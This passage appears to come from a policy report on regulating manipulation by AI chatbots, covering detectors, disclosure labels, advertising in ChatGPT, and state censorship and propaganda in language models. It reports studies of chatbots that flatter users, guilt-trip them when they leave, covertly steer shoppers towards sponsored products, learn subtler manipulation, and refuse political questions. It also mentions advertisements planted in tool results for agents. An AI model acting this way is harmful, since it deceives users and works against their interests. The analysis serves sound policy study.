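Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags are correct, or about 15%. The detector is right about most conversations, but there are 99 innocent ones for every manipulative one, so a small error rate on the innocent ones produces most of the flags. If a state fined the company New York's maximum of $25,000 for every flag, the mistaken fines would total more than $1.2 billion.

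The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the detector flagged only 0.5% of innocent conversations, about 65% of its flags would be correct. If 10% of conversations were manipulative, about two-thirds of the original detector's flags would be correct. Either level of accuracy would be too low for automatic punishment but still useful to an investigator.

Even the original detector would help with a first search, by narrowing a million conversations to 58,500 and raising the share of manipulative ones from 1% to 15%. A human could then read a sample of the flagged conversations and check any claims about stock against the shop's records, though reviewers would still disagree about borderline flattery.

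A company that blocks every flagged reply before the user sees it has no such second stage. It would therefore block many harmless replies, especially if undefined terms like New York's lead it to flag anything doubtful.

### Judging each case or listing tactics

Supporters of a general standard can reply that the law has never needed a precise test for manipulation. Courts decide whether someone committed fraud by looking at what the person said, knew and gained, and no statute lists every kind of fraud. Under the doctrine of undue influence, they can also set aside a gift or contract that someone obtained by abusing another person's trust. If an old man gives his house to the adviser who manages his affairs, an English court may presume undue influence without identifying which statement changed his mind, unless the adviser can show that the man decided freely.

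AI regulators already expect to assess each case individually, and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires this. Individual assessment is a good answer to the claim that a vague standard is no standard at all. Judges can consider the system prompt, training records, payments and the customer's circumstances together, while a detector processes only text.

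But a court examines one gift or sale at a time, usually after a complaint. An AI company has to decide in advance how its product will behave in millions of conversations, and it can't work out from a few judgments about bookshops how warmly an AI companion may say goodnight. Case-by-case judgement therefore works better for deciding whether to punish a serious wrong than for guiding engineers on what to build.

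A list of specific tactics gives engineers clearer instructions. De Freitas and colleagues had two people classify companion apps' replies to a goodbye using six defined tactics, and agreement between the two was 0.91 to 1 on every app. Smith and colleagues reached only moderate agreement on advice conversations. The companion app replies were easier to classify because each came straight after a goodbye and the reviewers knew what to look for. A legislature can make its own task easier in the same way by forbidding specific tactics at specific moments, such as making users feel guilty when they try to leave or falsely claiming that stock is low before a purchase.

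The drawback of a list, as supporters of general duties point out, is that a model may find a tactic that is not on it. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent manipulation by using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. A company that trains its assistant to avoid the tactics on a regulator's list could also end up teaching it subtler ones.

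A law can cover some of the gaps by combining a list of banned practices with a general standard, as the EU's 2005 directive does. The invented shortage would be on the list, so an authority would only have to check the stock. The remark about the dry book would fall under the general standard, and a court would have to decide whether it was an honest opinion. The court could not tell from the conversation alone, but it might be able to from the shop's records, if they showed that the assistant called books dry only when their publishers had not paid.

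## Whether disclosure and competition protect users

Some opponents of regulation think customers rarely need to go to court over a biased assistant, because a company can disclose that it is steering them, and customers who object can switch to a rival. Researchers have tested several kinds of disclosure in experiments. The evidence on competition comes mostly from economic models and from how AI companies have behaved since they began selling advertising.

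### What labels change

In the book-shopping experiment, more than half of the customers chose a sponsored book despite a warning and a "Sponsored" label. A label that only identifies the author as an AI may have no effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans, who each read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw a label attributing it to an expert AI, others saw one attributing it to a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw one believed it.

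*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment with a different result. People were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but not when they did.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a disclosure that worked much better. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy on behalf of a campaign, use facts and evidence, and hide its aim. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the same label with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

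Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a disclosure, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 among people who had seen the instructions. The AI label probably failed because nearly everyone already knew they had been talking to a chatbot (at least 98% of every group). People who saw the instructions argued back more and wanted heavier penalties for the campaign.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, and many American laws on AI companions impose a similar duty. These rules may help a young child who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, but they probably do little to make chatbots less persuasive.

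The bookshop's equivalent of the stronger disclosure would say that a publisher pays for the Roman history to appear, and that the shop has told its assistant to praise the book without mentioning the payment. Few shops would want to display that, so a duty to publish such instructions might stop companies from writing them. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested political arguments on issues they chose because people had been open to persuasion on them, and shoppers might react differently. The effect may also fade as people get used to the notice. And if a model's behavior comes from its training, the company has no instruction to publish.

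Flattery is often such a habit, and warnings about it have been less effective. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw a banner that also said this harms relationships and well-being.

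Both warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, by at most 0.18 standard deviations. Neither made people significantly less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The results are consistent with a small benefit, but not with anything like the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning doesn't feel personally relevant, or that flattery works by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not change.

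People also overlook disclosures. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers and tested it with 179 people. Even with a disclosure, 49% noticed no advertising. Participants found answers with unlabelled advertising more credible and helpful than answers with none, while labels made the chatbot seem less trustworthy. A company that looks only at user ratings therefore has a reason to leave the label off or make it easy to miss. Several participants asked the chatbot itself about the advertising instead of clicking on the disclosure, so requiring it to answer such questions truthfully might help more than small print.

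Users who suspect steering have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on earlier research in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight, at roughly twice the price, after a gentle nudge from the operator. A prompt of about two dozen words asking for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. The defence helps only users who think to try it.

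### Why a rival may keep quiet

If customers don't notice what a company is doing, an honest competitor could tell them. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why the competitor may not do so, using examples such as a printer that needs expensive ink.

Suppose a printer costs $100 to make and the ink costs nothing. Half of all customers ignore the price of ink when they choose a printer, and later pay $60 for it. The other half anticipate this expense and avoid it with $10 worth of trouble, perhaps by printing at the office. The manufacturer earns an average of $30 per customer from ink, and competition forces it to pass this on by selling the printer for $70. Naive customers pay $130 in total, while informed customers pay $70 and go to $10 worth of trouble.

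An honest rival that gave the ink away would have to charge $100 for its printer. That is less than the $130 total for a competitor's printer and ink, so the rival might run an advertisement about its competitors' ink. But a customer who understands the advertisement can buy a competitor's $70 printer and avoid the ink, for a total of only $80 in money and trouble. The rival has then paid to educate a customer who buys from its competitor. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

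In this simple version, the trap lasts as long as the average income from ink ($30) exceeds the cost of avoiding expensive ink ($10). The model also assumes that some customers never think about the hidden price, because if everyone expected hidden prices to be high, companies would reveal theirs. The trap also requires competition to return the ink profits to customers through a cheaper printer, since informed customers would otherwise have no reason to stay.

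A free assistant that earns commissions fits this model quite well. Naive users buy what it promotes, while informed users ask for a table and get the advice for free. If a rival charges $20 a month for unbiased advice and warns the public about the free assistant, people may mostly learn to use the free one carefully.

The model fits flattery less well. Ibrahim and colleagues warned people, who still couldn't simply discount what the chatbot told them, so an informed user has no easy way to enjoy a flattering chatbot without being influenced by it. A competitor might therefore gain by exposing a rival chatbot's flattery, if users want the flattery to stop.

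### Competition that rewards manipulation

George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that competition can produce manipulation. They compare markets to supermarket queues, which stay about the same length because shoppers quickly join any shorter one. Companies similarly look for unused ways to make money, so if they can profit from exploiting a human weakness, one of them eventually will. A company that refuses to exploit it may then lose business to competitors that do.

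Competition pushes companies to exploit a customer's weakness only if the weakness lasts, exploiting it is more profitable than serving customers well, and neither reputation nor law holds companies back. Akerlof and Shiller accept that reputable businesses, consumer groups and regulators often hold them back. Their argument explains why manipulation can persist in a competitive market, but not how much of it to expect. One of the six companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested never manipulated users when they said goodbye, so competition has not led every company to use this tactic.

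Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) give more precise conditions. In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, and the user only slowly learns how good it is. Some products are "glossy", meaning for a while they look better than they are. AI lets the platform learn which ones these are. If the gloss fades quickly, the platform can't exploit it for long, and users benefit from AI. If the gloss lasts, the platform does better by promoting low-quality glossy products, and users lose. A larger catalogue makes this worse because it contains more such products.

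The Roman history stops looking attractive when the customer reaches the first Latin sentence, so the shop can't fool the same customer for long. A bad food supplement or pension fund, however, may look good for years. The market should therefore discipline sellers best when customers learn soon after the purchase what they have bought. The model has only one platform, so it doesn't show whether a competitor would speed up that learning.

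### When steering pays

A company that considers steering a customer has to weigh the commission against the risk of losing her. Steering pays when

added sponsored sales × commission > share who notice × share of those who leave × value of a lost customer.

In the book experiment, the persuasive assistant raised sponsored choices by 38.8 percentage points compared with the search page, and 22.3% of customers reported bias. With a commission of $2 per sponsored choice, the shop gains about 78 cents per customer. If everyone who notices the bias leaves, steering is profitable only if a lost customer is worth less than about $3.48 to the shop.

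| Share of those who notice who then leave | Steering pays if a lost customer is worth less than: $2 commission | Same, with a $100 commission |
|---|---|---|
| All | $3.48 | $174 |
| A quarter | $13.92 | $696 |
| A tenth | $34.80 | $1,740 |

The top left figure supports relying on the market to protect users. If a regular customer brings a bookshop $30 of profit over the next few years, and everyone who notices the steering leaves, the shop would lose far more by steering her than it would earn. If fewer than about 12% of those who notice left, steering would be profitable even with such a valuable customer.

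Large commissions are more worrying. A company might earn $100 or more when someone takes out insurance or a loan, and people do this so rarely that the company loses little if they never come back.

With these figures, the shop would also have no reason to hide its persuasion, because open persuasion is more profitable whenever hidden persuasion is profitable. The instruction to hide it cut the added sales to 18.3 points, but 14.6% of customers still reported bias, so the break-even value falls to $2.51.

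The calculation covers only one purchase. A shop that steers customers on every visit collects more commissions but also gives them more chances to notice. The experimenters also asked people whether they had seen any bias, a question that a customer in a real shop might never consider.

### What users reward

Competition gives companies a reason to supply what users like, and users tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them to ones that push back. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more and rated it more highly, though it made them less willing to repair a relationship.

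OpenAI's withdrawal of the overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is good evidence that market pressure can protect users. Users mocked the update in public, and the company gave way without an order from any regulator. But by OpenAI's account, the few users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. Public ridicule worked because the flattery was absurd enough to share, and milder flattery might have passed the same trial and stayed in the product.

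A few months later, users pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) describes how the company replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, then brought it back within days because users attached to it protested. Replika, a companion app, similarly reversed its removal of erotic role-play after users reacted as if they had lost a partner. Goutbeek, a fellow at the European Policy Centre, concludes that attachment can keep users from leaving, much as friends keep people on a social network.

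At least for companion products, this weakens the Cato Institute's argument that chatbots are easy to leave. Complaints are not a reliable safeguard either. The most effective trick in the farewell experiments was promising one more thing, and users did not turn significantly against it.

### What happened when ChatGPT got advertising

In January 2026, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not influence answers and would be separate and clearly labelled. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Two days earlier, Google had said that it had no current plans for advertising in its Gemini app, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026).

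Anthropic ran advertisements saying that advertising was coming to AI "but not to Claude". According to Goutbeek, OpenAI's chief executive replied that his company would not put advertisements directly into its chatbot's responses. Competition worked much as its defenders hope in this case, because companies tried to win users by promising not to steer them.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February, for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. Free users could refuse ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's promise therefore limits a substantial business now, though it cost almost nothing in January, before the test began.

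OpenAI appears to have kept advertising and answers apart. SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 American shopping-related prompts in July. About 26% came with an ad, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Search Engine Land reports that only 3.63% of advertisers were also cited as sources in the answer above their ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design in which one system selects ads and another writes the reply.

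None of this proves that payment never affects an answer. Proving that would require comparing ChatGPT's answers about a brand with the answers it would have given if the brand had not advertised. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users can't audit this because they have no access to the training data or process.

The limits on where ads may appear have changed more. During the test, OpenAI was to keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. In April, it stopped blocking them by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) now let approved American advertisers promote products such as health insurance and personal loans. OpenAI did not strictly break its word, since it had said it would expand as its safeguards matured, but the original limit lasted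 only about two months.

The November version of the policies still excludes political advertising, as well as conversations that involve grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT.

PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI's new US privacy policy, dated 30 April, lets the company receive purchase data from advertisers and share user information with marketing partners. OpenAI could do both and still keep conversations private, but a user who had read only the January promises might not have expected it.

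Users do not appear to have strongly objected to advertisements. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people dismissed few advertisements. Labelled advertisements underneath an honest answer may not bother people much, and they are far milder than the persuasion in the book experiment.

Users who do mind advertising can pay to avoid it, though some can afford to more easily than others. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study by Emma Lurie and colleagues, who used 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see advertising.

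### Keeping payment out of answers

Goutbeek would ban paid influence inside AI answers now, while no major company depends on it. This looks like one of the least burdensome measures available, since it would barely affect companies that keep their promises but would still bind them if revenue later falls short. An authority could also check contracts and system prompts for evidence of paid influence, without deciding whether a sentence was manipulative.

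A ban on paid answers would not cover every way of steering a customer. In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, described in its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. ChatGPT's original answer remains separate, but in the new conversation the seller could do everything that the assistant did in the book experiment. The user knows who is paying, though labels made little difference in that experiment.

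A shopping agent can also steer customers through the questions it asks, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes. For example, the bookshop's assistant might ask the customer whether she would like a recent prizewinner, then truthfully say that the Roman history matches her answer. The evidence for this kind of steering comes from synthetic tests without human shoppers.

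Advertisers can also aim ads at the AI instead of the user. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines outside tools that put advertisements into the results a model reads while it works. An assistant could pass on a paid recommendation even if its maker sold no advertising. A ban would have to make someone responsible for these payments too, or advertisers would have an obvious way around it.

### Limits on advertising in emotional products

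*Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025) describes what a user who discusses symptoms of depression with ChatGPT might see if advertising were unrestricted. Goutbeek wants the EU to restrict advertising on any AI product that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. A company could avoid the restriction by showing that its product neither responds to therapeutic concerns nor simulates empathy.

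OpenAI's current advertising rules apply to individual conversations, so someone who became attached to ChatGPT on lonely evenings can still see advertisements when she asks it about dinner. The company therefore earns more if she grows attached. Restricting advertising across the whole product would remove that incentive, but it would also end advertising in most general-purpose chatbots, because people use the same chatbot to find recipes and to talk about grief.

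The obvious drawback is that fewer people would get free access. Goutbeek answers that if a chatbot works as therapy, it should go through medical approval and reach patients through the health system. He adds that nobody suffers a special injustice by losing free support that doesn't work. This argument is a little hasty, because he also cites evidence that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness, and a lonely person may value a chatbot that no doctor would prescribe.

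Subscriptions would not remove the incentive to create attachment either. Goutbeek points out that each message costs a subscription company money, so its ideal customer gets a lot of value from little use. But a subscriber who would feel guilty about leaving her AI companion is also likely to renew.

### Independent ratings

Goutbeek's model for ratings is Euro NCAP, an independent body that has crash-tested new cars and published the results since 1997. It cannot order manufacturers to do anything, but when it gave the Rover 100 one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making the car. Goutbeek cites research in which cars with five stars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than cars with two. That is a correlation, but carmakers had also insisted there was little room to improve safety, and later models proved them wrong.

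A similar body could test chatbots for flattery, guilt-tripping and poor responses to a crisis. It could hold long conversations in several languages, which few parents have the time or skill to do. People can also see ratings before they choose a product. Warnings during a conversation made people want to return less but didn't protect them from the flattery, so an earlier warning might do more good.

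Chatbots are harder to rate than cars. Every Rover 100 had the same bodywork, but a company can change its chatbot overnight. A model may also flatter only the users who respond to flattery. Testers would have to keep buying ordinary accounts and repeating their tests.

Many people enjoy being flattered and might ignore a chatbot's bad score for flattery, whereas nobody wants to be injured in a car crash. Ratings could matter more to parents, schools and employers, who choose chatbots for other people.

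### Assistants that answer only to the user

A customer could also bring her own assistant to the bookshop to read the shop's recommendations, check them against other sources and tell her about the Latin. The duty of loyalty would require this kind of service by law, but a company could also offer it by contract for a subscription fee.

For shopping, an assistant that the customer pays for is the most promising market remedy, because it reduces the shop's advantage in time and knowledge. *Just Ask for a Table* suggests that current models can produce a useful comparison when asked. But the assistant would need protection from advertisements hidden in its tools, and its maker would have to refuse commissions even when a shop offered more than the customer pays. Customers would find that as hard to verify as OpenAI's promise is today, so an independent auditor would need access to the company's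 contracts and instructions.

The approach is less helpful for users of companion chatbots. A second assistant could warn a man that his companion makes him feel guilty whenever he leaves, but only if he wanted its opinion and let it read months of private conversations.

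## How private manipulation compares with dangers created by the state

A customer who distrusts a bookshop's AI assistant can use her own instead, provided her government lets anyone sell her one. People who want government kept out of AI speech rely heavily on this point, since leaving a product is easier than leaving a country. But private manipulation and the dangers created by the state also differ in other ways, some of which make the company look worse.

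### Seven criteria

Much depends on the kind of state, so the table separates states with free elections and independent courts from those without.

| Criterion | AI company | State with elections and courts | State without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to leave | Easy for most shoppers, hard for attached users | Emigrate, or vote and wait | Emigrate, if the state allows it |
| Power to punish | Can close an account | Fines, prison, lost contracts, with a right to appeal | The same, with little hope of appeal |
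| Number of people reached | Users in many countries | Mainly residents | Residents, and foreigners through exported models and propaganda |
| Motive | Mostly money | Votes, policy, protecting citizens | Much the same, plus staying in power |
| Visibility | Instructions usually secret | Laws public, pressure often private | Laws public, detailed orders often secret |
| Accountability | Customers, courts, regulators, press | Voters, courts, press | Very little |
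| Reversibility | Can change a model overnight | Courts can suspend a rule, repeal is slow | Lasts as long as the rulers want |

The state clearly has more power to punish than companies do, but their motives are harder to compare. A government may want to protect its citizens, win an election or hide a massacre. Companies mostly want money, but they can have political aims too. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) mentions that xAI acknowledged a change to its chatbot Grok that had steered it towards a particular political topic.

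### Leaving when there is nowhere to go

Leaving a chatbot is much harder for people who have become attached to it, like the users whose protests persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Switching to another chatbot also achieves little if a few companies dominate the market and all of them train on ratings that reward flattery. People can still avoid chatbots altogether, which they cannot do with laws, but this will become harder if employers and public offices begin to require chatbot use.

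Companies can also reach more people than most governments can. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 700 million or more people used leading AI systems each week in early 2026, about twice the population of the United States. The number of users has grown since. A company can change a popular model for users in dozens of countries on the same day.

A government, however, can take away the alternatives. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Under rules it issued that summer, companies must pass a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A user in Shanghai who dislikes one chatbot's answers about a dissident can try another, but that chatbot must follow the same rules.

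### Political censorship in Chinese models

China's rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. To see how models behave under these rules, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. They took the subjects from events censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

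When asked questions in Chinese, the four models from Chinese companies refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

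Pan and Xu cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals, since Chinese models also differ in their training data and engineering. But the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which is hard to explain if the cause was weaker engineering. The Chinese model that refused least was also the only one released before the rules took effect, though a single model is weak evidence.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the activity was in China than when it was in a foreign democracy or an invented place. General caution about politics would not explain this difference. The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even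 when the organisers supported the government. Earlier research had found that China's censorship of social media also targeted organising more than expression.

The broader comparison between countries was inconclusive. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but randomly shuffling the country labels would produce a difference at least that large about 24% of the time. Excluding two of the American models eliminated the difference.

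Liu and colleagues also found the China effect in models that anyone can download. Someone in Ohio who runs one on her own computer may therefore get refusals that reflect Beijing's concerns, even though no Chinese official has power over her. She can switch to another model, so she is far better off than the user in Shanghai.

China is probably not the only case. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused questions about political figures when asked in Russian. But some refusals in the study meant only that a model did not recognise the person.

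### State media in everyone's training data

A state can also influence chatbots that it does not regulate, by filling the web with its own writing. Waight and colleagues examined this in six studies, five of them on China. They first compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared extensive wording with those articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

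Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded official websites from its training data would still leave most of the matching documents in.

The researchers then trained an open model, Llama 2, on more of the scripted articles. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 of them gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent.

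Nobody outside the companies can repeat that experiment on a commercial model, so the evidence about commercial models is indirect. When Waight and colleagues supplied the first ten words of phrases typical of Chinese state media, models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, which suggests that their training data included the phrases. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that did not concern China, the figure was about 50%.

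The last study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In countries with a less free press, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language. This is only a correlation, but the six studies together are good evidence that state media affect chatbots' answers. They did not measure whether users changed their minds.

The effect may be larger in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million state media articles and found that such articles made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

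These findings weaken the argument from exit. If competing companies train on the same web, a user who switches may get the same slant from the new chatbot. She also has little reason to switch, because the chatbot presents a ministry's view as its own summary. This influence may also be harder for an auditor to detect than the publisher's secret payment to the bookshop, which leaves a contract.

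### Covert influence operations

Some governments use AI models to write propaganda. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had shut down accounts belonging to five covert influence operations that had used its models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles. Two of the operations were from Russia, and one each came from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. OpenAI judged that none of them had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result, though it has an interest in saying so and could not see everything the operations did.

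AI seems to make state-backed propaganda cheaper to produce. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a Russian-backed website that posed as an American news outlet. After the site started using AI to rewrite articles, it published more of them on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as before.

Researchers disagree about how much of this material gets into chatbots. In March 2025, the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites in 33% of its tests. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a rate of 5% and attributed the problem mainly to a lack of reliable sources on some subjects. The result evidently depends on the questions asked, so neither figure is a good estimate of what ordinary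 users see.

### Conditions on the models Washington buys

The United States government has also set conditions on chatbots' answers, but only as a customer. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. They must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

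The order is much narrower than China's rules. It urges caution about regulating how privately sold models work, so a company can sell the public a different model. A company can also meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt. A similar disclosure halved a chatbot's persuasive effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget director's guidance, requires agencies to ask for basic documents about each model and a way for users to report biased answers. It exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the director extends it, which makes it easier to reverse than most laws.

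The contract wording has since become milder in one respect. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Its new clause calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but it also lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors the government chooses, and suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking is to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

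An agency that answers questions about pensions has good reason to want an assistant that doesn't volunteer political opinions. The worry is that the order names only one side's ideas as dogma, and that officials will decide what counts as ideological. If a company maintains a single model because that is cheaper than maintaining two, those officials' preferences could also affect the answers the public gets. Nobody appears to have measured whether this has happened.

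### How a company's tools become the state's

A government that wants to steer people can direct a company by law, hire it or pressure it. The company need not build anything new, because the instruction that makes the bookshop's assistant promote a Roman history could just as easily make it promote a minister. Cheong describes an experiment in which a writing assistant trained to favour certain opinions changed both what people wrote and what they thought afterwards. The assistant would presumably have had the same effect if a ministry had chosen the opinions.

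STOIC, the Israeli firm that OpenAI identified, may be an example of a state hiring a private company. In June 2024, the *New York Times* reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for STOIC's campaign, which partly targeted American lawmakers. The ministry denied any involvement.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a government can pressure an AI company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* found the government's broad punitive measures probably unlawful and noted that the company had no chance to respond. In August 2026, a federal judge in California called the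 designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

The government then won in another court on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the judges split 2–1 and were considering a separate designation with a different legal basis. The dispute was about military use, not what a chatbot tells the public, but a government with this power could try to use it against a company over its chatbot's answers.

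Anthropic could at least take the Pentagon to court. American companies can also rely on *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private businesses into punishing or suppressing views the officials dislike. A Chinese company has no comparable protection against the internet regulator, which can fine it or shut it down. But an American company may still prefer to give in quietly to an important customer, and if nobody reports the pressure, judges cannot stop it and voters cannot punish it.

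Someone who fears only the state still has a reason to limit what companies can do. If a companion chatbot never stores a user's confessions, no official can demand them. If companies never build a system for putting paid messages into answers, a government can't take it over. Limits on state power also protect people from manipulation by companies, because a company that needs an official's goodwill may steer its users in ways that please that official.

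Some rules that protect people from manipulation by companies can increase the danger from the state. An age check that stores passport details might protect children from flattery while creating a record of who talks to which chatbot. Limits on data and paid influence are safer than letting the government approve a chatbot's answers. Disclosure could also help. Vought's guidance lets agencies ask companies whether they changed a model to comply with another government's rules. Users would benefit from the same information, which should also cover requests from their own government.

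### The American doctrine of state-created danger

American lawyers use "state-created danger" for a constitutional doctrine much narrower than the dangers discussed so far. It grew out of *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). Social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was abusing his son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights. The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits what the state may do to people, but generally does not require it to protect them from one another. The main exception is for people in the state's custody, such as prisoners.

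The majority observed that the state had not created the dangers Joshua faced or made him more vulnerable to them. From this, many federal appeals courts have inferred that officials can be liable when they create or increase a danger. In *Kneipp v. Tedder* (1996), police officers stopped a drunk woman and her husband one night, let him go home and left her to walk back alone. She ended up unconscious in the cold and suffered brain damage. The appeals court let the claim against the officers proceed. Victims usually have to prove that officials did something that increased the danger and that their conduct was far worse than careless. The Supreme Court has never adopted this doctrine. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), it rejected a related claim by a mother whose estranged husband killed their three daughters after the police failed to enforce a restraining order.

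If a companion chatbot harms a child, the parents almost certainly have no constitutional claim against a state for failing to regulate it. They might have one if a public school had assigned the chatbot to pupils even though school officials knew it encouraged self-harm.

Legislatures can still act. The majority in *DeShaney* said that the people of Wisconsin could make the state liable in such cases through ordinary lawmaking. Legislatures forbid assault and fraud although the Constitution does not generally require them to protect anyone from either. The doctrine therefore gives no reason for government to address only the dangers it creates. The constitutional limits on chatbot laws come mainly from the First Amendment.

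### When the government itself manipulates

The First Amendment gives Americans little protection from manipulation by their own government. Under the government speech doctrine, the government need not be neutral when it speaks for itself. In 2009, the Supreme Court relied on this doctrine to let a city in Utah keep a Ten Commandments monument in a park while refusing a religious group's monument. By the same reasoning, an agency could run a chatbot that praises the president's policies and never mentions his critics.

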